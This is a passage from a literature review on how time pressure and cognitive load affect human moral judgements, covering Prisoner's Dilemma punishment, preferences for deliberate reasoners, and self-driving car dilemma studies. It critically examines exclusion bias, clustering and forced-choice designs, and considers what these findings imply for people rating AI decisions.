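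The evidence gives moderate support to the claim that heavy load makes people harsher about accidents, but its effect on judgements of failed attempts is unsettled. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) rely on the claim more confidently in *Bounded Morality*, citing the childlike judgements of adults under load as part of a case that human morality reflects limited mental resources. They argue that an AI system trained to imitate human judgements directly could inherit those limits. This concern is reasonable for ratings from overloaded people, but the failed manipulations suggest that ordinary distraction may not be enough to make people harsher about accidents.

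### Punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had to pay to punish, unlike people who only rate a story. Participants played the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each gained 10 cents, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. After seeing what the partner had done, the participant could spend up to 5 cents to take away ten times as much from the partner. Each person played 20 rounds, each with a different computer-run partner, and half of the partners cooperated.

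Philippsen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of punishment by whether each player had cooperated or defected. *Moral punishment* is a cooperator punishing a defector, *hypocritical punishment* is a defector punishing another defector, and *antisocial punishment* is a defector punishing a cooperator. They warn against inferring much from these labels, since someone who punishes "morally" may just want revenge. They also estimated a *punishment bias*, the tendency to punish regardless of what the partner did.

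The analysis assumes that a participant who cooperated with a defector punishes for that reason with probability *M*. Failing that, the participant may still punish because of the bias, with probability *b*. When both players cooperated there is nothing to punish, so any punishment counts as bias:

P(punish | participant cooperated, partner defected) = M + (1 − M) × b

P(punish | both cooperated) = b

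The equations for the other two kinds of punishment have the same form as the first. In an invented example, unhurried players punish 62% of defectors and 5% of fellow cooperators, so M is (0.62 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 0.60. If hurried players also punish 62% of defectors but 15% of fellow cooperators, M falls to 0.55. Counting only the punished defectors could miss this change, which is why the bias needs to be separated out.

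In the first experiment, 104 people had five seconds for each decision, with a countdown, and 102 had unlimited time. Time pressure reduced moral punishment and increased antisocial punishment and the bias, while hypocritical punishment did not change. The effects were small, and the largest was on the bias. The limit was not very severe, since people with unlimited time took a median of only 3.5 seconds to decide on punishment, compared with 2.4 seconds under pressure. The instructions also told the first group to hurry and the second to deliberate carefully, so the instructions and the countdown may explain as much of the difference as the shorter time does.

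*Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) was an earlier, similar test of load, with 206 participants in a laboratory. While playing the game, the load group heard piano tones through headphones and had to classify each as one of three notes. Each tone repeated every second until they responded. The other group only played the game.

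The table compares these results with those from Philippsen and colleagues' second experiment, in which 508 people either decided on punishment at their own pace or had to deliberate for 30 seconds first.

| Measure | Time pressure (Philippsen and colleagues) | Load (Mieth and colleagues) | 30-second delay (Philippsen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | No reliable change | Lower | Lower |
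| Moral punishment | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Hypocritical punishment | No reliable change | No reliable change | Higher |
| Antisocial punishment | Higher | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Punishment bias | Higher | Higher | No reliable change |

Time pressure and load both made punishment less selective. Players were less likely to punish defectors specifically for defecting and more likely to punish regardless of what their partner had done. Players who punished spent 3.7 cents on average, and load did not change this amount. The bias toward punishing regardless of the partner's behavior fell in the second half of the game for players without load but not for those under load, who seem not to have become more selective with practice.

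The delay increased moral punishment but did not reduce the bias, perhaps because the comparison group was already deciding without a deadline. Removing a deadline could make people punish less indiscriminately, even though making unhurried people wait does not. The experiments used different samples, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The effect of deliberation on punishment also depended on what people thought about during the wait. In a third experiment, all 527 participants had to wait 30 seconds. Those told to consider how fair the partner had been and whether the partner deserved punishment used more moral punishment, used less antisocial punishment and showed less bias than those told to consider their own account balance. A rater with plenty of time could therefore still spend it thinking about something irrelevant.

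A defecting partner had just cost these participants money, and Philippsen and colleagues accept that some of the moral punishment may have been retaliation. They suggest repeating the experiments with a third party who has lost nothing, which would be closer to the position of someone rating an AI system.

### Fast and slow reasoners

Raters may also judge how an agent reached its decision. Wim De Neys and Matthieu Raoelison ran 13 studies on this, published in *Communications Psychology* as *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks*. Dolan (2025) describes them in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*. In the first seven, people read short descriptions of someone who solved a complex reasoning problem either quickly by intuition or slowly by deliberation, and rated that person's intelligence and trustworthiness.

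The first study had 239 participants, and the next six had between 184 and 241 each. People preferred the slow reasoner even when both reasoners were described as 95% accurate. Saying that the fast reasoner did not *need* more time didn't change this preference, which also appeared in samples from France and India. In one study, participants could win a bonus by betting on who would solve a problem, and they were far more likely to bet on the slow reasoner. Two studies gave the same descriptions to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, with 240 queries each, and both models also favoured the slow reasoner. Those two studies measured ratings by AI, so they don't show how people judge AI.

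Studies 10 to 13 tested whether the preference depends on careful thought. Some participants had only a few seconds to rate, and others had to memorise a grid with several crosses while rating. Both groups still preferred the slow reasoner. De Neys takes this to mean that the preference is intuitive. The preference could still have weakened, and Dolan gives no figures for its size under load.

In a later study, *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) asked 241 people to rate six profiles that varied in both accuracy and thinking style, and again found higher ratings for deliberation. None of these studies had participants judge whether an act was right. The problems had objectively correct answers, and De Neys cautions that people may prefer gut feeling in more personal or value-laden decisions.

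If the preference extends to moral decisions, a hurried rater may still give an AI system credit for appearing to deliberate. De Neys asks whether people trust a model more when it presents a long chain of reasoning than when it gives a quick answer. If they do, a long explanation could raise a rating even when the rater has no time to check it.

### What would have to hold for an AI system

The findings about accidents apply only when intention and outcome differ. In most harmful trade-offs they don't differ in this way, because the agent foresees the harm. If a self-driving car swerves and kills its passenger as its software predicted, the death is not an accident in Buon and colleagues' sense. The findings are more relevant when a prediction fails. Suppose an AI dispatcher sends the only ambulance to the larger of two reported crashes, but that report turns out to be false and someone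 dies at the smaller crash. A rater under load might condemn the dispatcher for the death and give too little weight to the information it had.

Raters must also give the system's intentions some weight when they have time to think, and they may not. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of debates about autonomous vehicles, says that people tend to judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes. If so, load can't reduce the weight on an AI's intentions by as much. Under the simple rule, if load lowers the weight on a human's intention from 5/6 to 1/2, the rating of an accident rises from 2 to 4. If load lowers the weight on an AI's intention from 1/6 to 0, the rating rises from 6 to 7. The agent effect would shrink under load, although raters would still judge the AI more harshly.

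Intentions are also harder to establish for an AI system. According to Kupfer, people take mental states into account unevenly because they look for information about them only when it is worth the effort. A rater who doubts that a system has intentions, or suspects that the only relevant ones are its developers', has little reason to make that effort. A log of the system's goals and predictions might help, but a hurried rater may not read it, and a harsh rating would then result from missing information.

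Load might change whether the rater attributes a mind to the AI at all. *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots* cites earlier research in which different factors led people to perceive a mind in robots depending on whether they were thinking fast or slow. If so, load could alter both the intentions raters attribute to an AI and the weight they give them, and experiments in which people judge other humans can't show the combined effect.

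The results on moral punishment are harder to apply to ratings of AI decisions, because a rater normally pays nothing to give a low score and has not been harmed by the decision. The increase in indiscriminate punishment is more likely to carry over, since it does not depend on what the other player did. If it does, hurried or preoccupied raters should give lower scores even to AI decisions that harmed nobody.

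## Five seconds or thirty to decide what a self-driving car should do

Frank and colleagues rushed people who were judging a machine, so their seven studies are some of the most direct evidence on how time pressure affects ratings of AI. Because participants were choosing how to program the car, the results concern the rules it should follow and may not apply to how people assign blame after a crash.

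### One pedestrian against one passenger

For Study 1, Frank and colleagues recruited 807 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them between $0.18 and $0.35 each. They randomly assigned each person a time limit of five or thirty seconds and a perspective to imagine, either the car's passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. They chose the five-second limit after a pilot with 26 people.

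Most participants spared the pedestrian whatever their time limit, but those with five seconds to decide did so more often. They sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of decisions, compared with 36.5% for those with thirty seconds. These percentages cover only 609 people, because Frank and colleagues excluded the other 198 for answering too slowly or too quickly.

Perspective made less difference. People imagining themselves as the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian in 22.8% of decisions, compared with 32.4% for those imagining themselves as the passenger and 30.7% for observers. Even the imagined passengers mostly sacrificed the passenger, so self-interest can't have been the main motive. The effect of the time limit did not reliably differ between perspectives.

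Random clicking can't explain the result either, since the hurried group was further from an even split than the unhurried one.

Frank and colleagues report the effect as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an answer are the share of people who gave it divided by the share who didn't:

Five seconds: 0.215 ÷ 0.785 = 0.274

Thirty seconds: 0.365 ÷ 0.635 = 0.575

Odds ratio: 0.274 ÷ 0.575 = 0.48

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so 0.48 means that hurrying roughly halved the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian. Hurried people were 59% as likely as unhurried people to do so (21.5% versus 36.5%), not 48% as likely.

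The published odds ratio is 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.65). It comes from a regression that adjusts for perspective, gender, age, driving-licence status and frequency of car use. Chance differences between the groups could explain some of the gap between 0.44 and 0.48, but adjusting for other influences usually moves an odds ratio away from 1 even when the groups are perfectly balanced.

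Suppose half the participants are men and, given thirty seconds, 50% of men and 20% of women sacrifice the pedestrian. If hurrying multiplies the odds by 0.44 for both groups, these figures fall to 31% and 10%. Across all participants, the share falls from 35% to 20%, an odds ratio of 0.47. Women in Study 1 did sacrifice the pedestrian less often than men, so we should expect a small difference like this between the odds ratio within each group and the overall one.

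### Following the effect through the online studies

In Study 1 the car was heading for the pedestrian, so sparing the pedestrian meant swerving, and hurried participants might have chosen this simply because they preferred to intervene. In Study 2, Frank and colleagues had the car head for a barrier, which would kill the passenger, so sparing the pedestrian meant staying on course. Hurried participants still spared the pedestrian more often, which rules out a preference for intervening as the explanation. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, cognitive load may just have made students more willing to act.

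Study 3 added a second passenger, so sparing the pedestrian would now kill two people. In Study 4 the second passenger was a child. Both studies kept the five-second and thirty-second limits. The table shows the percentage of participants who sacrificed the pedestrian, with the five-second group first in each pair. The last column shows unadjusted odds ratios, calculated from the average of the three perspectives.

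| Study | People analysed | As pedestrian | As passenger | As observer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one passenger | 609 | 17.5 / 28.7 | 23.1 / 42.2 | 23.8 / 38.1 | 0.48 |
| 2: one passenger, car heading for barrier | 603 | 17.0 / 24.2 | 22.0 / 41.3 | 22.4 / 29.1 | 0.56 |
| 3: two adult passengers | 286 | 4.3 / 60.0 | 28.8 / 50.0 | 26.4 / 42.2 | 0.24 |
| 4: adult and child passengers | 308 | 11.5 / 56.6 | 34.4 / 50.0 | 34.0 / 57.4 | 0.30 |

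The published regressions give 0.46, 0.37 and 0.24 for Studies 2, 3 and 4, but these aren't three independent replications, because Frank and colleagues combined each study's participants with those from the previous study. For instance, the 0.46 for Study 2 is based on all 1,212 people from Studies 1 and 2.

The most striking contrast is in Study 3, where 4.3% of hurried people imagining themselves as the pedestrian chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, against 60.0% of unhurried people. But the study's six groups averaged only 48 people each, so 4.3% is about two people. The 60.0% is also odd, because it means that unhurried people were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian when they imagined being the pedestrian than when they imagined being the passenger. Study 4 produced a similar gap, which makes chance a less likely explanation. There, hurrying multiplied the odds of sacrificing the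 pedestrian by 0.11 for imagined pedestrians and by about 0.47 for imagined passengers. The difference between these effects was reliable, but its interval was very wide.

In Studies 5 and 6, Frank and colleagues let people answer at their own pace, recorded how long each answer took, and included that time in the regression. Slower answers were more likely to favor sacrificing the pedestrian, with odds ratios of 1.06 in Study 5 and 1.04 in Study 6, apparently for each extra second. This agrees with the earlier pattern, but because people chose their own pace, it can't show that hurrying changed anyone's answer.

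The two studies were designed to test other influences. In Study 5, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian. Frank and colleagues suggest that people held the front-seat passenger partly responsible for a car that nobody was driving, just because the passenger sat where a driver would.

In Study 6, participants were less willing to sacrifice pedestrians who crossed at a red light, though crossing on red should have made them more willing. When the researchers looked at the pictures again, they realised that participants might have thought the red light was for the car. Study 7 used a clearer picture, and crossing on red multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.63. The ambiguous picture may therefore have reversed the result even though participants had no deadline, and someone with five seconds has less chance to work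 out what such a picture means.

### People dropped for their response times

The survey software in Studies 1 to 4 could not stop people from answering late, so Frank and colleagues dropped anyone in the five-second group who took longer than seven seconds and anyone in the thirty-second group who took less than seven. This removed about a quarter of the sample in Study 1 and a slightly larger share in the next three studies, where the samples fell from 848 people to 603, from 393 to 286 and from 428 to 308.

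Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the time limit. Dropping people for their response times undoes this, because it removes slow people from one group and quick people from the other. If slow and quick people tend to give different answers anyway, the remaining groups will differ even if the time limit had no effect.

In the invented example below, the time limit changes nobody's answer. Half the participants adapt their speed to the limit, a quarter are always quick and a quarter are always slow.

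| Type of participant | Share of each group | Sacrifice the pedestrian | Dropped from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 25% | 15% | Thirty-second group |
| Adapts to the limit | 50% | 30% | Neither |
| Always slow | 25% | 45% | Five-second group |

With everyone included, 30% of each group sacrifices the pedestrian. After the exclusions, the five-second group contains only quick and adaptable people, of whom (25 × 15% + 50 × 30%) ÷ 75 = 25% sacrifice the pedestrian. The thirty-second group contains only adaptable and slow people, of whom (50 × 30% + 25 × 45%) ÷ 75 = 35% do. Dropping a quarter of the sample has created a ten-point difference even though the time limit had no effect. If the limit had a real effect, the exclusions would add to it.

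This bias requires a link between speed and answers, which Frank and colleagues found in Studies 5 and 6, where slower participants sacrificed the pedestrian more often. In the example, the spurious difference is a third of the gap between always-slow and always-quick people, so producing the full 15-point difference in Study 1 would take a gap of 45 points. If the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian rise by 4 to 6% a second, and 20% of people who answer in four seconds sacrifice the pedestrian, then 32 to 39% of those who answer in twenty seconds would do so. That gap is 12 to 19 points, which would produce a spurious difference of 4 to 6 points. On these rough assumptions, the exclusions could account for a substantial part of the difference in Study 1 but not all of it. The bias would be larger if most of the dropped people came from one group, but the article gives only the total number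 dropped.

A much larger project found that excluding participants could account for an entire effect. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined experiments from 21 laboratories in which 3,596 people decided how much money to contribute to a group. The experiments tested cooperation among people and did not involve AI. Half the participants had to decide within ten seconds and half had to wait at least ten. When only those who followed these instructions were counted, the hurried group contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the group told to wait. With everyone included, the difference was −0.37 points (confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86).

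In their main analysis, Bouwmeester and colleagues included everyone, even the roughly 66% of the hurried group who missed the deadline. This is called an *intent-to-treat* analysis. It preserves random assignment, but people who were never really hurried dilute any effect of hurrying.

David Rand, who led the original cooperation study, wrote in his reply, *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (2017), that the result for the full sample was still consistent with a true effect of up to about 5.5 points. He also suggested that the visible countdown had backfired. People who saw it reach zero and found that they could still answer might have become confused or annoyed, started deliberating, or decided that their choice no longer mattered. The same could have happened in Frank and colleagues' online studies, which also showed a countdown and accepted late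 answers.

Rand then looked for signs of bias. After he adjusted for personal characteristics that the laboratories had measured, such as trust in others and experience of similar games, the difference among compliant participants was 11.8 points. This is evidence against bias from those characteristics, but unmeasured ones could still have biased the result. He also designed the analysis after seeing the results. His reply makes it reasonable to doubt that the effect on cooperation is exactly zero, but it doesn't make the 10-point figure trustworthy.

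Frank and colleagues defend their seven-second cutoff with a *floodlight analysis*, which finds the range of a continuous measure, such as response time, over which an effect is reliable, and a *correspondence analysis*, which maps how categories of response go together. They took both as support for seven seconds as the boundary between intuitive and deliberate decisions. But a cutoff can separate fast answers from slow ones and still leave different kinds of people on each side. It would be more useful to also report the same comparison with all 807 people included.

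### The laboratory study and the pooled estimate

Frank and colleagues avoided the problem in Study 7 by enforcing the deadline. They gave 128 people in a Danish laboratory either five or sixty seconds for each decision. If time ran out, the program moved on and showed the dilemma again later until the participant answered it in time, so nobody had to be dropped.

Each person judged 28 dilemmas from each of the three perspectives, 84 decisions in all. The dilemmas varied in the number of passengers and pedestrians (one, two or four), whether a child was present, which way the car was heading and whether the pedestrians were crossing on red. The hurried group first practised by choosing which of two pictures had more circles.

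Hurried participants again sacrificed pedestrians less often than unhurried ones. The rates were 38.8% against 49.6% among observers, 32.1% against 43.1% among participants who imagined being pedestrians, and 54.9% against 57.9% among those who imagined being passengers. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (interval 0.65 to 0.79).

The average gap of about 8 points is smaller than those in the online studies. Removing the exclusions may have reduced bias, but Study 7 also used different people and dilemmas, and its participants had far more practice. They reported feeling less pressured as the session went on.

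The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the 10,752 decisions in the regression came from only 128 people, and someone who spares the pedestrian in one dilemma is likely to do so in the next. Frank and colleagues mention no correction for this. A standard rough correction multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person.

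If m is 84 and ρ is assumed to be 0.1, the margin triples and the interval becomes roughly 0.53 to 0.96. If ρ is 0.2, the interval becomes 0.47 to 1.07, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers also tested hurried and unhurried people in separate batches, so differences between sessions could have added to the effect.

They pooled the six online studies in an internal meta-analysis, leaving out Study 7 because its design was so different. The overall effect of intuitive decision-making was −0.54, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.38. The article gives no unit for this figure, but it is close to the sum of the gaps for the three perspectives, averaged over Studies 1 to 4. If they calculated it that way, the average drop per perspective is about 18 percentage points.

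The researchers estimated that 69.9% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They had expected this because the dilemmas varied so much. Pooling the studies makes the estimate more precise, but it can't remove a bias they share, such as any bias from the exclusion rule used in Studies 1 to 4.

Together, the seven studies make it likely that a five-second limit moves people towards sparing the pedestrian. The effect was in the same direction in every study that manipulated time, including the one that excluded no participants. Its size is much less certain, and the 8 points from Study 7 are a safer estimate than the 15 from Study 1.

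### Whether hurry made people less utilitarian

Frank and colleagues describe the shift towards sacrificing the passenger as a move to a deontological doctrine. Studies 1 and 2 can't support that, because one person dies either way. A preference for saving the pedestrian could come from a rule against running people over, or from a belief that someone inside a car has a better chance of surviving. The instructions ruled out survival, but a participant with five seconds may still judge by what usually happens in crashes.

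Studies 3 and 4 set two lives against one, and hurried participants gave far fewer utilitarian responses in both. Comparing Study 2 with Study 3 seems to suggest that hurried participants gave less weight to the number of lives. Adding a second passenger raised the average share who sacrificed the pedestrian from about 32% to 51% among unhurried participants, but left it at about 20% among hurried ones.

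Dual-process theory predicts this result, but there are other explanations. The two studies recruited separate samples, and the people in Study 3 were five years older on average. Hurried participants may have failed to notice the second passenger, which would be a factual mistake rather than a different moral choice. The exclusion rule kept only people who took at least seven seconds in the unhurried group and only quicker people in the hurried group, so the unhurried group may have contained more people who habitually count the victims.

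Study 7 could have settled much of this, because in some of its dilemmas the pedestrians outnumbered the passengers. If hurrying only made people care less about numbers, they would spare a lone pedestrian more often and a group of four pedestrians less often. These changes would roughly cancel out over a balanced set of dilemmas, but they didn't, which suggests that hurried people favoured pedestrians as such.

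The number of people at risk affected participants' choices. Having four passengers instead of one multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 4.59, and having four pedestrians instead of one multiplied them by 0.21. But Frank and colleagues report these effects for the hurried and unhurried groups combined, so we can't tell from them whether having only five seconds weakened people's concern for numbers.

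One result gives some support to their interpretation. About a week before Study 7, participants had judged written dilemmas, including the footbridge case. Those who were more willing to approve of direct physical harm, such as pushing the man, were also somewhat more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian (odds ratio 1.14). Their judgements of less direct cases, such as the trolley switch, did not predict this choice. People may therefore spare the pedestrian partly because they are averse to direct harm, though the correlation is small and has the same problem of repeated answers.

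Frank and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer who wants responses driven by norms and emotion could get them by allowing less time. But Darius-Aurel Frank seems wary of relying on hurried answers. He told Schrøder (2019), in *Is AI ready to make life and death decisions?*, that we can't assume our intuitive moral decisions are the ones we would "ultimately go for". None of the seven studies tested this by asking hurried participants to reconsider the same dilemma without a deadline. Some participants might have changed their minds, but in similar work on human dilemmas, most people kept their first answer.

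## A fifteen-second limit and the option of having no preference

Five seconds is very little time to take in two pictures and choose between them. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a November 2021 survey in which Suzanne Tolmeijer and three colleagues gave people fifteen seconds and the option of having no preference. They considered the Moral Machine and similar surveys unrealistic, partly because people had unlimited time and only two options. Their participants said what they wanted a self-driving car to do in a coming crash, so the survey is direct evidence about ratings of AI.

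The 406 participants came from Prolific. Each saw eight scenes, all drawn from the viewpoint of the car's passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car could swerve, sparing the pedestrians but endangering its passengers, or stay in its lane. Participants could also answer "no preference". The scenes varied in the colour of the traffic light and in whether the car and the road each held one person or three. For each scene, 198 participants had 15 seconds and the other 208 had no time limit.

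Tolmeijer and colleagues chose the 15-second limit after a pretest in which 15 people took an average of 15.5 seconds. They wanted slight pressure that most people could cope with. A limit close to the average is mild because a few slow answers can raise the average well above the typical time, and the limit doesn't affect people who would have answered sooner anyway. In the main survey, participants missed the deadline in only about 6% of scenes.

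### A difference of three or four points

Tolmeijer and colleagues predicted that time pressure would make people more likely to choose swerving. In their regression, time pressure had a coefficient of 0.092 (p = 0.047), which barely supports the prediction.

In their table of answers, hurried participants chose swerving in 962 of 1,494 answers and unhurried participants in 1,012 of 1,664. Those counts give shares of 64.4% and 60.8%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. Almost all of the difference came from "continue", which made up 20.1% of unhurried answers and 16.9% of hurried ones.

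The coefficient is hard to interpret, so the percentages are safer to rely on. The article calls the model a logistic regression, in which a coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, but the raw counts give a value of 0.153. The published figure looks more like the result of a probit regression, a related method that uses the scale of the normal curve. On that scale, the raw difference is 0.094.

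Other features of the scenes affected answers more than the time limit did. When there were equal numbers of people in the car and on the road, participants chose swerving in 68% of answers if the car had a red light and 57% if it had a green one. They chose it in 71% of answers when pedestrians outnumbered passengers and 55% when passengers outnumbered pedestrians.

The p-value is also too low, because one person's eight answers are not independent. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention no correction for this, and their standard error is about what 3,158 independent answers would produce. With about 7.8 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the rough correction applied earlier to Frank and colleagues' laboratory study increases the margin of error by 30% and raises the p-value to about 0.13. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to about 0.20. A second regression, which predicted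 "continue", gave a p-value of 0.069 for time pressure before any correction. On its own, the survey is weak evidence that a 15-second limit changes ratings.

### Answers that came too late

The analysis left out every scene in which a participant ran out of time. The 198 hurried participants should have given 1,584 answers, but 90 are missing. No answers are missing from the unhurried group.

Those 90 are unlikely to be a random selection. Slow answers tend to come from hesitant people and, as Kim and colleagues found, from less clear-cut dilemmas. Nobody knows what the missing answers would have been, but the two extreme cases set limits on the result:

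If none were "swerve": 962 ÷ 1,584 = 60.7%

If all were "swerve": 1,052 ÷ 1,584 = 66.4%

In the first case the difference from the unhurried group's 60.8% disappears, and in the second it grows to 5.6 points. Neither extreme is likely. If the missing answers had split the same way as the unhurried group's, the hurried share would be 64.2%, almost the same as the share from the published counts. The missing answers therefore probably didn't create the difference, but the data can't rule it out.

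Recording a missed deadline as one of the answers is riskier. Walker (2020), in *Evaluating Human Decisions During Time and Actor Independent Variables*, modelled a web survey on the Moral Machine and collected fifteen decisions from each of 202 people. Some imagined being in a self-driving car, and others imagined driving or standing by. The hurried participants had five seconds to get ready and three to choose. If they ran out of time, the software recorded that the car had continued. Hurried participants appeared less willing to make the car swerve (p = 0.002), but Walker acknowledges that the default answers contributed to this.

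Walker's rule would reverse the result of the 15-second survey. Counting the 90 missing answers as "continue" would raise that option's share in the hurried group from 16.9% to 21.7%, above the unhurried group's 20.1%. Time pressure would then seem to make people less willing to swerve, even though their choices had not changed.

Accepting late answers avoids the gap but weakens the pressure. In *Moral Judgment and Autonomous Vehicles*, Bruno gave 206 people three written dilemmas in which a self-driving car must either run over five people or kill the participant, its only passenger. Everyone had up to 75 seconds to read the dilemma and both outcomes. One group then had eight seconds to answer, though the survey still accepted later answers. A second group had to wait a minute before answering, and a third had no time limit.

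The time conditions made no reliable difference (p = 0.32). The overall percentages in the thesis don't match those for the separate dilemmas, but averaging the separate dilemmas gives 49% utilitarian responses in the hurried group, and 49% and 58% in the other two. Bruno accepts that the manipulation may have been too weak. Participants could easily have decided during the reading time, before the eight seconds began. Groups of about 70 people could also be too small to detect an effect of a few percentage points.

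### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

The overall difference in the 15-second survey is small, but the table shows larger ones. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, with the hurried group first in each pair. The last column excludes "no preference" answers.

| Viewpoint | Swerve | Continue | No preference | Swerve, among stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 60.5 / 65.9 | 19.0 / 20.5 | 20.6 / 13.6 | 76.1 / 76.2 |
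| Pedestrian | 65.8 / 61.6 | 16.5 / 19.3 | 17.7 / 19.1 | 80.0 / 76.2 |
| Observer | 66.9 / 54.8 | 15.4 / 20.4 | 17.7 / 24.8 | 81.3 / 72.9 |

Hurried observers chose swerving 12 percentage points more often than unhurried ones. Missing answers can't account for that, because even if none of the observers' 25 missing answers had been "swerve", the hurried share would be 63.8%, still nine points higher. Among participants who imagined being passengers, hurried ones chose swerving less often because more of them answered "no preference". The last column shows that hurried and unhurried passengers who stated a preference were equally likely to favour swerving.

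This comparison is exploratory, so it is weak evidence that people who picture their own death become undecided under pressure while uninvolved observers become bolder. Tolmeijer and colleagues predicted separate effects of time pressure and viewpoint, but not that one would depend on the other, and the regression they report has no term for the combination. Splitting a result three ways after seeing the data also gives three chances to find something striking.

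Chance differences between the groups can be larger still because each observer judged eight scenes. If five of the 68 unhurried observers had answered "no preference" every time, they would have supplied 40 of the group's 135 such answers. Those 40 answers would add about seven percentage points to the group's "no preference" rate, which is the whole gap between hurried and unhurried observers. A new study could show whether the pattern is real if researchers predicted it in advance and analysed the results by person.

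The mix of scenes also doesn't seem to have been the same for all three viewpoints. For scenes with more pedestrians than passengers, the published counts include 523 answers when the light was green and 266 when it was red, whereas a balanced set would have about 395 of each. This makes it harder to say why the effect of hurrying differed between viewpoints, though it doesn't bias the comparison between hurried and unhurried people who shared a viewpoint.

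### What a forced choice would hide

Participants answered "no preference" in 18.9% of cases. The Moral Machine and the study by Frank and colleagues offered only two options, so people with no preference had to pick one or leave.

The consequences are clearest in the scenes where passengers outnumbered pedestrians and the car had a green light. Of 272 answers, 124 were "swerve" (46%), 93 were "continue" (34%) and 55 were "no preference" (20%). If those 55 answers had been forced choices between swerving and continuing, the share for swerving could have been anywhere from 46% to 66%. If they had split in the same proportions as the other answers, it would have been 57%, and a researcher could have reported that most people want the car to swerve, even though fewer than half of the answers favoured swerving when "no preference" was an option.

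A forced choice can also distort a comparison between hurried and unhurried raters. Suppose people with no preference click on whichever picture catches their eye when they're rushed, but choose the less drastic option when they have time. The two groups would then give different answers even though neither had a moral preference for time pressure to change.

Tolmeijer and colleagues couldn't identify any feature of the scenes that reliably led people to answer "no preference". People used the option somewhat more when the car and the road held equal numbers (20.5%) than when pedestrians outnumbered passengers (15.8%), which would make sense if they chose it because the two outcomes seemed equally bad. But they also used it in 18.7% of answers when passengers outnumbered pedestrians. Some may have objected to making the choice at all, or wanted to finish sooner. Researchers can't tell these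 reasons apart from a single button, but the difference matters for setting a policy. A person who thinks both outcomes equally acceptable would presumably accept either rule, while a person who objects to the question may accept neither.

Time pressure hardly changed how often people chose the no-preference option overall, which made up 18.7% of hurried answers and 19.1% of unhurried ones. The 90 missing answers also complicate this comparison, because some people without a preference may have let the time run out instead of choosing that option. If all 90 came from such people, the hurried share would be 23.3%.

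### Compared with shorter limits

Hurried people spared pedestrians more often in the 15-second survey, as they did in the five-second experiments. The gap between hurried and unhurried participants was less than 4 points in the survey, compared with 15 in Frank and colleagues' first online study and about 8 in their laboratory. The tighter limit may have caused the larger effect, but the comparison can't establish this because the studies also differed in their pictures, how they treated late answers, how long the unhurried group had, and whether participants could decline to choose.

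Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute their result to an instinct to swerve around an object in the road. In their scenes, swerving always spared the pedestrians, so a preference for swerving would look the same as a preference for sparing pedestrians. Frank and colleagues separated the two by having the car head for a barrier, and people under time pressure still favoured the pedestrian.

*Think Fast*, a University of Edinburgh study by Miles, is also evidence against an instinct to swerve, although it tested people's decisions about their own driving, not their judgements of AI. Participants saw pedestrians in the road and roadworks in the other lane, and each said whether they would swerve or stay in their lane, once with a seven-second limit and once without. Under the limit, they were 1.23 times more likely to avoid the pedestrians and 1.32 times more likely to stay in their lane. Both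 could rise only if staying in lane sometimes avoided the pedestrians. At least in those scenes, hurried people seem to have protected pedestrians without any urge to swerve.

The size of that effect depends on whether the ratios compare probabilities or odds. If 60% of unhurried answers avoided the pedestrians, a ratio of 1.23 would raise that share to 74% with probabilities but only to 65% with odds. Participants were also almost five times more likely to hit the pedestrians if the car had a passenger, a far larger effect than the time limit had. Miles found no significant preference for a utilitarian framework and concluded that dual-process theory is too crude to explain the choices.

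Walker's web survey included scenes where the car could hit either people or a bollard, and hitting the bollard would kill its passengers. Time pressure multiplied the odds of choosing the bollard by about 1.7 (p = 0.012), a result like Frank and colleagues'. Walker then tested a similar choice in virtual reality, where participants mostly sacrificed themselves with or without time pressure. Walker concluded that the earlier difference had been a false positive.

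Even much tighter limits don't stop people from responding to the number of lives at stake. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of a simulated automated vehicle and could intervene to move it into the other lane. Five pedestrians appeared between one and three seconds before impact, sometimes with a single pedestrian in the opposite lane. Participants avoided the group of five. All the participants had to decide quickly, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have made them avoid the group more often.

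Hurried people may also favour pedestrians because it seems the more respectable answer. *Rushing towards virtue* describes an experiment in which 1,500 Americans filled in a questionnaire that measures how far people present themselves in a socially desirable light. In an intent-to-treat analysis, those assigned to answer quickly gave more socially desirable answers. The questionnaire didn't cover AI or harmful trade-offs, so the link to self-driving cars is a guess. The 15-second survey gives this explanation little support. Swerving should look most admirable when it would kill the rater, yet people who imagined themselves as passengers were the only group who didn't choose it more often under time pressure.

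## Whether pressure acts differently when the agent is an AI

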